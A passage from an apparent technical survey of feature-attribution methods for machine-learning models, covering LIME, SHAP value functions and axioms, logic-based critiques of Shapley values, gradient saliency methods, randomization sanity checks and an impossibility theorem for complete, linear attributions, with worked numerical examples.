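Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. The tone belongs to the whole image, so no list of regions can explain the label. Even a feature with a definite location may be split across regions. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel of a certain shape is bright. If the shape lies within one region, that region correctly gets a coefficient of 1. If it extends over p regions, each gets about 1/2^(p−1) when the kernel is wide. Each coefficient is then about 0.5 for two regions but only about 0.002 for ten, although removing any one of the ten would switch the detector off.

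The replacement colour can also hide a region's importance. By default, LIME fills a removed region with that region's average colour. A patch of plain blue sky looks the same after removal, so it gets a coefficient near zero even if the network depends on it.

Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) argue in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* that pixels are often the wrong level of description, and that pixel importance scores show association, not causation. The second criticism is only partly fair to LIME, which removes parts of the image at random and so measures a real effect of removing them. But the coefficient for a bird's beak measures only the effect of greying it out, which doesn't tell a reader how the beak's curve affects the prediction.

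The variant DSEG-LIME uses a separate neural network, Segment Anything, to divide photographs into objects and parts, and audioLIME divides music into voices and instruments. People recognise these units more easily, which makes the explanation more readable. But both methods add another opaque step, and the network being explained may not divide its input in the same way.

### When a straight line fits badly

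Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is highly non-linear even near the input. They suggest estimating the fit and showing it to the user. A common measure is R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the linear surrogate accounts for. Tan and colleagues found that LIME's R² was close to zero on photographs at the two smallest widths they tried, 0.25 and 0.5. The surrogate was almost constant at these widths, but LIME could still rank its coefficients and highlight the "top" regions.

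A high R² doesn't guarantee a good local explanation either. In the window example, R² rises from 0.5 with a window of ±2 to 0.68 with ±4, even though the wider window is less informative about what happens near 4. With ±1 the fit is perfect because there is no variation to explain.

Other variants replace the straight line with a quadratic curve (QLIME), a decision tree (LIMEtree), or a rule under which the prediction stays the same (Anchors, also by Ribeiro and colleagues). For the window example, the ideal rule is "x is at least 3", which describes the model better than any slope. But a curve or a tree is harder to read than a short list of coefficients, and a rule doesn't show how much each feature contributes.

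There is often little evidence about which remedy works best. Knab and colleagues found no public code for about half of the methods, and many of the papers compared their variant only with the original LIME.

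## SHAP: Shapley values and the choice of what an absent feature means

LIME's coefficients depend on how wide a neighbourhood the user chooses. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, instead weights its samples by a formula from game theory. It has become even more popular than LIME. Lundberg and Lee's paper had more than 34,000 citations by May 2025, according to a count quoted in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026).

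The formula removes one arbitrary choice but leaves another, which is what the model should output when a feature is absent. Calculating the feature's share of a prediction requires that output, but most models have no way to leave a feature out. The rule that supplies these outputs is called the value function. Two value functions can give different shares for the same prediction by the same model.

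### Dividing a prediction among its features

Lloyd Shapley devised the formula in the early 1950s to divide what a group of players earns together. In SHAP, the players are the features, and a group of features is called a coalition. The value function v assigns a number to every coalition S: the model's output when only the features in S are known. Adding feature i to the coalition changes this number by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The Shapley value of feature i is a weighted average of these changes:

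φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum covers every coalition S that leaves out feature i, where |S| is the number of features in S and n is the total number of features. The weights make the Shapley value the unweighted average, over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time, of how much the output changes when feature i is revealed.

In the loan network that subtracts 0.6 only when low income and high debts occur together, revealing the applicant's income first changes nothing, and revealing the debts then lowers the score by 0.6. In the opposite order, income gets the whole −0.6. Each feature's average over the two orders is therefore −0.3.

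### What the axioms settle

Lundberg and Lee justified the formula by showing that it is the only one with certain desirable properties, or axioms. They left out much of the proof, which van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, supplies. There are four axioms:

- Local accuracy: the features' values, added to the output when no features are known, give the model's actual output.
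- Missingness: a feature that is missing from the case, perhaps because a measurement failed, gets zero.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every coalition get the same value.
- Consistency: if a feature's contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one model as in another, its value is at least as large too.

Van Batenburg shows that symmetry does not follow from consistency, although Lundberg and Lee thought it did and therefore considered it redundant. A rule that always reveals income before debts satisfies the other three axioms, but in the network above it gives 0 to income and −0.6 to debts instead of the even split that symmetry requires.

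The four axioms determine how to divide up the values given by the value function v, but not what those values should be.

### One prediction, two baselines

The simplest value function replaces every absent feature with its value in a fixed baseline. Consider a model that outputs 1 if x1 and x2 are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The case to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 1.

| Known features | Output with baseline (0, 0) | Output with baseline (0, 1) |
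|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 0 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of x1** | **1/2** | **1** |
| **Shapley value of x2** | **1/2** | **0** |

With baseline (0, 0), whichever feature is revealed second raises the output from 0 to 1, so each gets half the credit. With baseline (0, 1), x2 already has the value 1, so revealing it never changes the output and x1 gets all the credit.

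Both columns satisfy all four axioms, and each is a correct comparison with its own baseline. But a reader who sees only "x2: 0" could easily conclude that the model ignores x2, even though setting x2 to 0 would change the output.

The same thing happens with images. If the baseline is a black image, any region that is black in the photograph gets an attribution of exactly zero. A network may distinguish a handwritten 4 from a 9 by the gap at the top of the 4, but a black gap gets no credit. LIME can miss the importance of a plain region in a similar way.

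### When one feature copies another

Most SHAP users average over many baselines, usually a sample of the training data, rather than choosing one. The two main ways to do this differ when features are related.

The interventional version, also called marginal, keeps the known features at their values in the case and draws the absent ones from the data regardless of the known values. The conditional version draws the absent features only from cases that share the known values. If income is known to be £20,000 and debt is absent, the conditional version uses the debts of people who earn £20,000, while the interventional version uses everyone's debts.

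Suppose a model outputs x1 and ignores x2. In the data, x2 is always a copy of x1, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. For the case (1, 1), the average outputs are as follows:

| Known features | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of x1** | **1/4** | **1/2** |
| **Shapley value of x2** | **1/4** | **0** |

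The two versions differ only in the row for x2. Someone who learns that x2 is 1 can infer that x1 is 1 and that the output is therefore 1. The conditional version gives x2 credit for this information. In the interventional version, x1 is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so learning x2 doesn't change the expected output.

The conditional version therefore measures how much an observer learns about the output from each feature, while the interventional version measures how much the output changes when someone sets a feature. In the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts re-arrest, a conditional value for race could be well above zero even if the tool never used race. An auditor checking whether it used race would need the interventional version and the ability to run the tool.

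A second model that outputs x2 and ignores x1 agrees with the first model on every case in the data. The conditional values are 1/4 and 1/4 for both models, so they cannot show which feature a model uses. The interventional values are 1/2 and 0 for the first model and 0 and 1/2 for the second, which correctly shows the feature each one uses.

But the interventional version can distinguish the models only by running them on inputs such as (1, 0), which never occur, and this can produce odd results. For example, a model that outputs x1 + 10 × (x1 − x2) also agrees with both models on all real cases, but its interventional values are 5.5 for x1 and −5 for x2. These values accurately describe how the formula responds to inputs that never occur. The conditional version avoids such inputs, but it requires an estimate of how the features vary together, which is hard to make when few cases share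 the known values.

Researchers do not agree on which version "SHAP" refers to. Létoffé and colleagues define it with the conditional average, while *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) defines it with the interventional one and calls that the most common choice. Both cite Lundberg and Lee. The two versions give the same values when the features are independent, but real features rarely are, so a SHAP chart is hard to interpret unless it is labeled with its value function and background data.

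### How software estimates the values

A model with n features has 2ⁿ coalitions, which is about a million for 20 features and more than a billion for 30. If the value function averages over 100 background cases, an exact calculation that evaluates every coalition runs the model 100 times for each one. Computing Shapley values exactly is #P-hard for neural networks in general, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the ways to make a logical formula true.

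KernelSHAP works on any model and, like LIME, uses a regression. Van Batenburg proves that the Shapley values are the only solution to a particular weighted linear regression in which each coalition is a data point. Coalitions that contain almost no features or almost all of them get the largest weights, and the fitted model must exactly match the outputs for no features and for all features. KernelSHAP fits this regression to a sample of coalitions. On the loan network that penalises only the combination, KernelSHAP assigns −0.3 to each feature, whereas LIME's answer depended on the kernel width.

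TreeSHAP works only on decision trees and models made of many trees. It uses the branches of a tree to calculate exact Shapley values quickly instead of trying every coalition. DeepSHAP is for neural networks. It calculates contributions for small parts of the network and passes them back layer by layer from the output to the inputs. This is fast but approximate.

Estimates can be poor even for small models. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared the SHAP software's estimates with exact Shapley values on 3,200 cases from six datasets, using decision trees with 6 to 10 yes-or-no features. The software ranked all the features in the correct order in only 113 cases, or 3.5%. A single swap between two nearly equal features counts as a failure here, but about 30% of the cases had more than eight pairs of features in the wrong order, out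 of at most 45.

### Provable bounds for neural networks

The error in an estimated Shapley value is hard to judge when the exact value cannot be computed. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution, VeriSHAP, which calculates guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the exact value.

VeriSHAP uses techniques that prove facts about a network's output over a whole range of inputs at once. For example, if a neuron computes 2a − b, and a and b are both between 0 and 1, the result must be between −1 and 2. Carrying such bounds through every layer gives bounds on the output. VeriSHAP does this for a large group of coalitions at a time, so it can bound a feature's contribution to all of them without running the network on each.

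At first these limits are usually too wide to be useful, so VeriSHAP splits the group into coalitions that include some other feature and coalitions that don't. Suppose it finds that income contributes between 0 and 0.2 when age is unknown and between 0.4 and 0.6 when age is known. Each half has a total weight of 1/2, so the Shapley value of income is between 0.2 and 0.4. VeriSHAP keeps splitting until the limits are narrow enough or meet. It doesn't need to split a group further if the feature's contribution is the same throughout that group.

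Boetius and colleagues tested VeriSHAP on networks trained on standard tables of data, with the interventional value function, 100 background cases and a time limit of 600 seconds. The table shows the median time needed to find each value to within 10% or 1% of the network's output, or exactly:

| Dataset | Features | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 25 | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
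| Breast cancer | 30 | 49 s | 322 s | not reached |
| Sonar | 60 | 13 s | not reached | not reached |

The standard exact program, which tries every coalition, ran out of memory beyond 20 features. So VeriSHAP raises the limit for exact values from about a million coalitions to about 30 million, and for rough bounds to about 10¹⁸. Other factors besides size also limit it, because VeriSHAP failed to find even rough bounds on three datasets with fewer than 60 features. A margin of 10% is also wide for 60 features. If the features shared the output equally, each would get less than 2% of it, so the rough bounds probably can't rank most of them.

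VeriSHAP took 34 seconds to find exact Shapley values for a picture of a handwritten digit divided into 64 squares, which have more than 10¹⁹ coalitions. This case was favourable because the value function used a single baseline of zeros and the output turned out to be constant across many coalitions, which VeriSHAP could then handle together.

VeriSHAP is useful for checking faster methods. On three datasets, KernelSHAP could not match its accuracy even with the largest samples that fitted in memory. One run of KernelSHAP is much quicker, but it doesn't show how far off the result may be. On a mushroom dataset, estimating the error by repeating the run 100 times took 346 seconds, while VeriSHAP found the exact values in 25 seconds. However, an exact value still depends on the value function. Boetius and colleagues say they aim only to calculate the values correctly, not to defend SHAP's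 axioms.

### A feature that the output never needed

Huang and Marques-Silva argue that even exact Shapley values mislead people about which features matter. They judge the values by a standard from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. The abductive latent explanations for prototype networks rest on the same idea. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

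In this example, a model outputs 1 if x2 is 1 or x1 is 0, and outputs 0 otherwise. All four inputs are equally likely, and the case to explain is x1 = 1, x2 = 1. When x2 is 1, the output is 1 whatever x1 is. Fixing only x1 at 1 does not guarantee that output, because the output is 0 if x2 is 0. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore {x2}, and x1 is irrelevant.

The Shapley values depend on averages. The output is 1 for three of the four inputs, so v is 3/4 when neither feature is known. It is 1/2 when only x1 is known, 1 when only x2 is known, and 1 when both are known. This gives

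x1: 1/2 × (1/2 − 3/4) + 1/2 × (1 − 1) = −1/8

x2: 1/2 × (1 − 3/4) + 1/2 × (1 − 1/2) = 3/8.

The values add up to 1/4, the difference between the actual output and the average, as local accuracy requires. But x1 gets −1/8 even though it is irrelevant. The features in this example are independent, so the conditional and interventional values are the same.

### An irrelevant feature in first place

In that example, x2 at least has the larger value. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives a stronger example, in which an irrelevant feature ranks first. The model has four features, each 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 only if x1 is 0 and exactly one of x2, x3 and x4 is 1. One could think of it as a badly designed alarm that is on when x1 is 0 and sounds only if exactly one of its three sensors, x2, x3 and x4, has detected something.

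In the case (0, 0, 0, 0), the alarm is on, no sensor has detected anything, and the output is 0. With all three sensors at 0, the output is 0 whether or not the alarm is on, so the only minimal sufficient set is {x2, x3, x4}. Changing any one sensor to 1 would set off the alarm. But with all 16 inputs equally likely, the Shapley value is 0.1719 for the on-off switch, x1, and −0.1198 for each sensor, so the switch has the largest value in magnitude even though it is the only feature that makes no difference to this output.

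To see how often this happens, Marques-Silva and Huang checked every function of four yes-or-no features except the two whose output never changes. Each of these 65,534 functions has 16 possible inputs, which makes 1,048,544 cases.

| What the Shapley values do | Cases | Functions with at least one such case |
|---|---|---|
| give an irrelevant feature a value other than zero | 781,696 (74.6%) | 65,320 (99.7%) |
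| rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one | 105,184 (10.0%) | 40,448 (61.7%) |
| give a relevant feature zero | 43,008 (4.1%) | 7,800 (11.9%) |
| rank an irrelevant feature first | 1,664 (0.16%) | 1,248 (1.9%) |

The percentages are higher for functions than for cases because a function counts if even one of its 16 cases has the problem. An irrelevant feature ranked first in about one in 630 cases. Most of these functions are arbitrary tables of zeros and ones, so the percentages don't show how common the problem is in models trained on real data.

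In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove that for any number of features from four upwards, there is a function and a case in which an irrelevant feature ranks first. They build the function like the alarm, with one feature as the switch and all the others as sensors. The proof does not show that such functions are common.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) anticipates the objection that its counterexamples are artificial. It replies that there are enough of them to show that Shapley values will mislead people about arbitrarily many classifiers. That is true, but someone deciding whether to use SHAP on a particular model would also want to know how likely it is to mislead them about that model.

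### Two meanings of "no influence"

A defender of Shapley values can reply that x1 does affect the average output. In the model "x2 OR NOT x1", learning that x1 is 1 while x2 is still unknown lowers the average from 3/4 to 1/2, and the value of −1/8 correctly reflects this drop. Likewise, learning that the alarm is on doubles the chance that it will sound, from 3/16 to 3/8, so x1 has a positive value. A feature is relevant if it is ever needed to guarantee the output, while its Shapley value measures how the average output changes as someone learns the features, so a feature can matter in one of these ways and not the other.

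The critics point out that supporters of Shapley values have promised more than this. They quote Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, who applied Shapley values to explanations before Lundberg and Lee and wrote in 2010 that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets zero. If this means a feature that makes no difference to the model's output for any input, the promise holds for interventional Shapley values, because every contribution in the formula is then zero. But an applicant who had just been refused a loan would probably take it to mean a feature that made no difference in their case, and the alarm example shows that the promise is false in that sense.

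Shapley values are harder to defend in another example from Létoffé and colleagues. Their model outputs 1 whenever x1 is 1. When x1 is 0, it outputs −1/2 if x2 is 0 and 3/2 if x2 is 1. At (1, 1), x1 alone guarantees the output of 1. Changing x1 to 0 would raise the output to 3/2, while changing x2 would not affect it. But the Shapley values are 0 for x1 and 1/4 for x2.

The zero is an average of two effects that cancel out. Learning x1 raises the average output by 1/4 if x2 is unknown and lowers it by 1/4 if x2 is known. The researchers chose the outputs so that the effects would cancel exactly. In an ordinary model, large effects in opposite directions could still partly cancel, leaving the feature with a small value. The same group has constructed similar examples in which the output varies smoothly with the features, so the problem doesn't depend on sudden jumps.

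So the criticism shows that people can't safely read a ranking of Shapley values as a list of which features determined a particular output, or of which ones to change to get a different output. Many people read SHAP charts this way, and Létoffé and colleagues want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions drawn from them. That seems reasonable where a conclusion relied on this reading. But the criticism doesn't show that Shapley values are wrong as averages, so a study that used SHAP only to describe average effects could still be sound.

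### Corrected SHAP scores

In their first paper, Huang and Marques-Silva doubted that a new definition of Shapley values could solve the problem and still be practical to compute. By 2025 they and Létoffé had decided that the fault lay with the value function, not with Shapley's formula. They proposed a replacement in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* and developed it in Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), *The Explanation Game*. The new value function is

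v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise.

For a numerical output, users can choose how close another output must be to count as the same. Shapley and Martin Shubik used a similar function in 1954 to measure voting power. They gave a voter credit for turning a losing coalition into a winning one. Here a feature gets credit for turning an insufficient set into a sufficient one. Applied to the earlier examples, the formula gives these scores, with the features in order from x1:

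| Example | Ordinary values | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| x2 OR NOT x1, at (1, 1) | −1/8, 3/8 | 0, 1 |
| the alarm, at (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.172, −0.120, −0.120, −0.120 | 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| the model with outputs 1, −1/2 and 3/2, at (1, 1) | 0, 1/4 | 1, 0 |

The scores are always zero for irrelevant features and positive for relevant ones. They also work when the outputs are categories such as "cat" and "dog", for which an average makes no sense. With ordinary Shapley values, changing the numbers used to code the categories can change the ranking of the features. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) also uses the Banzhaf index, another measure of voting power, which weights all coalitions equally.

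Unlike ordinary Shapley values, the corrected scores don't show how far the output is from average, because they always add up to 1, or which features pushed it up or down, because none is negative. The guarantees behind the scores must also hold for every possible input, however strange. Suppose the loan network, which refuses only people with both low income and high debts, also approves anyone whose age is entered as 140. Guaranteeing a refusal then requires fixing the applicant's age as well, so income, debts and age each get 1/3.

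Computing the scores is difficult too. For some kinds of classifier, including decision trees, a program can quickly check whether a set of features is sufficient, but for a large neural network this may be impossible in practice. Marques-Silva and colleagues' program nuSHAP therefore checks only a sample of inputs, such as the training data. A set counts as sufficient if no case in the sample matches the case being explained on those features but has a different output.

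The program then adds features in random orders. In one of the team's examples, only features 1 and 2 together guarantee the output, and the order is 3, 1, 4, 2. The set first guarantees the output when the program adds feature 2, so feature 2 gets a point. A feature's score is the share of orders in which it gets the point. Sampling enough orders brings the error below a chosen limit with a chosen probability.

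That limit covers only the error from using random orders. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are accurate for the sample but not necessarily for the model. For example, if few cases in the sample share the applicant's income, income alone may look sufficient only because the sample contains no counterexample. But a sample of real applicants would contain nobody aged 140, so age would no longer get a third of the credit.

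Létoffé and colleagues compared the feature rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. The average overlap was 0.84 for the iris flower dataset, which has four features, and 0.70 for a dataset with six. It was below 0.25 for most of the datasets with more than 40 features and 0.0 for handwritten digits. Their conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" is too strong for the datasets with few features. Even a low overlap doesn't show which program is right, because nuSHAP and SHAP measure different things.

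The corrected scores don't distinguish the two loan networks either. Suppose each feature can have only the applicant's value or the typical one. In the network that subtracts 0.3 for each problem, low income alone guarantees a refusal, and so do high debts alone. In the network that penalises only the combination, a guarantee requires both. The corrected scores are 1/2 and 1/2 for both networks, just as the ordinary values were −0.3 and −0.3. The minimal sufficient sets are {income} and {debts} for the first network, but {income, debts} for the second. An applicant who saw those sets would know whether to fix both problems or just one, but the scores lose that information because they combine the sets into a single number for each feature.

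## Gradient attribution and the impossibility theorem

Unlike LIME and most versions of SHAP, gradient methods need access to the network's weights, but they require far less computation. They use backpropagation, the procedure also used to train networks, which works backwards from the output through the layers. A single pass finds the gradient for every input feature, which is the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes.

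### Four methods

The plain gradient uses this rate as the feature's score. Gradient times input multiplies the rate by the feature's value. If a model computes 3x₁ + 2x₂ and x₁ is 4, the gradient gives x₁ a score of 3. Gradient times input gives it 12, the amount x₁ adds to the output.

Integrated Gradients also needs a baseline. It follows the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by how far the feature has moved:

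scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line from x′ to x.

Grad-CAM scores places in an image given to an image network. The network's last convolutional layer holds a stack of coarse grids, each showing where some learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score over that grid, adds up the weighted grids, and sets negative totals to zero. If grid A has a weight of 2 and grid B has a weight of −1, a square with 3 in A and 1 in B scores 5, while a square with 0 in A and 4 in B totals −4 and so scores 0. Software enlarges the result to the size of the image, so the objection about receptive fields in prototype networks applies here too.

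### Zero and one, both correct

Consider f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output equals x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the methods give these scores:

| Method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | slope at 2 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 2 × 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | 2 × 1/2 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 1.5 | 0.5 × 0 | 0 |

The 1/2 is the average slope between 0 and 2, since the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second.

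Zero is the right answer if the question is whether a small change in x would alter the output, because the output is still 1 when x is 1.9 or 2.1. If the question is how much of the difference from the baseline output is due to x, the right answer is one, because only x changed.

The two loan networks show the same contrast. Let a and b measure how far income and debts have moved from the typical values (0) to the applicant's (1). One network computes 0.8 − 0.3a − 0.3b. The other lowers its output only when both features have moved, and a smooth version of it computes 0.8 − 0.6ab. Integrated Gradients gives −0.3 to each feature in both networks. The plain gradient at the applicant's values is −0.3 for each feature in the first network and −0.6 in the second, so it distinguishes the two networks. But its scores for the second add up to −1.2, twice the actual drop in output.

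*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The methods probably disagree partly because they measure different things.

### Maps from networks with random weights

For images, software usually displays the scores as a saliency map, in which brighter pixels have larger scores. The maps often outline the object, which makes them look convincing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues pointed out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, produces similar images without using a network. They proposed two tests of whether a map depends on what the network has learned.

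In one test, they replaced the learned weights with random ones, working down from the layer nearest the output, and compared each new map with the original. They did this in 17 stages for Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs, and tested small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In the other test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

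The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each layer and so produces cleaner images, barely changed when the weights were randomized. The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depended on the comparison. The outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomization, but the correlation with the original fell to zero almost immediately when the scores kept their signs. The outline remains visible because both methods multiply by the input, so black pixels score zero whatever the network computes, as they do in SHAP with a black baseline.

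Later researchers accepted the principle behind the tests but disputed some of the conclusions. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noted that a picture of a digit contains nothing but the digit to highlight, so even a random network's map may mark it. They created tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the picture. In one, they joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the espresso. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one. These example maps don't measure how often this happens across images, but they show that guided backpropagation can depend on training.

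In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticise using the test to rank methods. Pure noise gets an excellent score because two noisy maps don't resemble each other. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which gives the plain gradient an advantage. Binder and colleagues also blurred the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 photographs and measured how far the network's output fell. By this measure, guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients.

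Randomizing a layer may also leave much of the network's behaviour intact. In ResNets, some connections carry signals around each layer, and the network's outputs before and after randomization remained strongly correlated. A faithful map should then stay similar. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomization affects a map at all, but not which of two passing methods is better.

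Researchers still use the test, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary check, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out one common measure of visual similarity because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) found that the conclusions about images do not carry over directly to text.

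*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes random networks as a control for interpretability research in general. The title refers to an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. Several methods that examine a network's internals have likewise produced plausible explanations of random networks.

### Two curves with the same score

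A method can pass the randomization tests and still mislead people about the network, because passing shows only that the attributions depend on the weights. A loan applicant wants to know something more specific, such as whether a higher income would raise their score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of methods cannot reliably support such inferences.

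The family consists of methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output over the baseline, which SHAP's developers call local accuracy. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

Integrated Gradients has both properties under mild smoothness conditions, and so does interventional SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but have not proved one. The plain gradient, LIME and gradient times input are not complete. In the example above, gradient times input gave 0 although the output differed from the baseline output by 1.

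One variable is enough to see the problem. Compare f(x) = x with g(x) = x(3 − 2x):

| x | f(x) | g(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.88 |

With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, any complete method must give x a score of 1 in both f and g, since x is the only feature and both outputs rise from 0 to 1. But raising x slightly above 1 raises f and lowers g. The score doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on the outputs at the two endpoints, not on the slope at x = 1.

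### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns what a model does as one feature varies within a window around its current value. It assumes that the feature can vary continuously there and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the window. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes any model that behaves in the chosen way inside the window and is made of straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this second assumption, because networks built from the function max(0, x) can reproduce any such shape.

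Suppose someone reads the scores and uses any rule, possibly a random one, to decide whether the output rises or falls with the feature. Let p be the rule's lowest probability of being right over all models with a particular rising behaviour in the window, and q the lowest probability over all models with a particular falling behaviour. The theorem states that

p + q ≤ 1.

A coin toss achieves 1/2 + 1/2, so no rule does better than guessing by this standard.

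The proof constructs two models that behave differently inside the window but get the same score. Take an input of 1, a baseline of 0 and a window from 0.8 to 1.2. Inside the window, the rising model outputs x and the falling model outputs 2 − x, so both output 1 at the input. The models can take any shape outside the window, so let both be linear between x = 0 and x = 0.8, with the rising model going from 1 down to 0.8 and the falling model from 1 up to 1.2. Both then output 1 at the baseline too, so completeness forces both scores to be 0. If the rule outputs "rising" with probability r when the score is 0, it is correct with probability r for the rising model and 1 − r for the falling model, and these probabilities add up to 1.

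The same construction works for any score and any behaviour inside the window, because a steeper line outside the window moves the baseline output, and so the score, as far as necessary. With many features, the proof uses a model that is a sum of one-feature functions, and linearity ensures that the other features cannot affect this feature's score.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two practical tasks. One is recourse, which here means finding out whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better output. The other is detecting spurious features, for example by checking whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. They mention a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patient survival overall. The theorem shows that a value of zero cannot justify this conclusion by itself.

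For small enough changes to a feature, the plain gradient correctly shows whether the output is sensitive to that feature, while Integrated Gradients and SHAP can still fail. The gradient can also fail for larger changes. In the first example, it would fail for someone at x = 2 who wanted to know the effect of a drop to 0.5.

### A worst case over a class of models

In the theorem, p and q are the lowest probabilities over all the models in the class, so a rule could be right about 99% of the networks that people train and still satisfy p + q ≤ 1. Extra knowledge about the model can also make the scores informative. If the model is linear, for instance, dividing a feature's Integrated Gradients score by the feature's difference from the baseline gives the exact slope.

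Bilodeau and colleagues also give a result about averages for models of the form ax² − x (and higher powers), where the coefficient a is drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 and the input is 1. For certain baselines, a complete and linear score differs in sign from the slope at least a quarter of the time.

However, their proof assumes that the baseline values average zero, a condition missing from the stated result. Without it, the baseline can be close to the input, and the score then follows the local slope much more closely. For example, a single baseline of 0.9 meets the stated conditions and gives a score of 0.19a − 0.1, while the slope is 2a − 1. These have different signs only when a is between 0.5 and about 0.53, which happens about 1% of the time.

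### Experiments on trained networks

To see what happens in practice, the team trained 10 networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 test examples per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction. They checked whether the attributions predicted both the direction of the output's change (recourse) and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature (spurious features).

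SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. The plain gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, where the experiments tested single pixels, every method was close to random guessing.

These results depend partly on how the team read the scores. For recourse, they took a high score to mean that raising the feature raises the output. Suppose a linear loan model adds 0.1 for every extra £10,000 of income, and an applicant earns £10,000 less than the baseline. Income then gets a score of −0.1, which under this rule would suggest that the applicant should earn less. Dividing the score by the difference from the baseline, −£10,000, would correctly show that earning more raises the output.

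This may help explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average, since no value in the data lies below the minimum. The team chose the rule because earlier studies had interpreted scores this way. The recourse experiments are therefore good evidence against a common way of using attributions, but weaker evidence that the scores contain no information about how trained networks respond.

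### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then running the model on the relevant inputs. For the refused loan applicant, one run with a typical income is enough to tell the two networks apart.

Checking a whole range of values takes more runs, and a guarantee requires a limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose an auditor wants to detect any rise of at least 0.01 as one pixel varies over a range of 0.05, and knows that the output never changes by more than the pixel does. If the output rises by 0.01 somewhere, it must be above its starting level over at least a fifth of the range. Each run at a random value in the range therefore has at least a one in five chance of detecting the effect, and 11 runs detect it more than 90% of the time. If the pixel has no effect, the test never reports one.

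The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features when features can act together. For 10 pixels, the team estimates about 20,000 queries. Their formula assumes that the affected region extends on both sides of its peak, so the estimate is too low if the peak is at the edge of the range. If the effect appears only in one corner, the same reasoning gives about 22 million queries.

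### Replies and extensions

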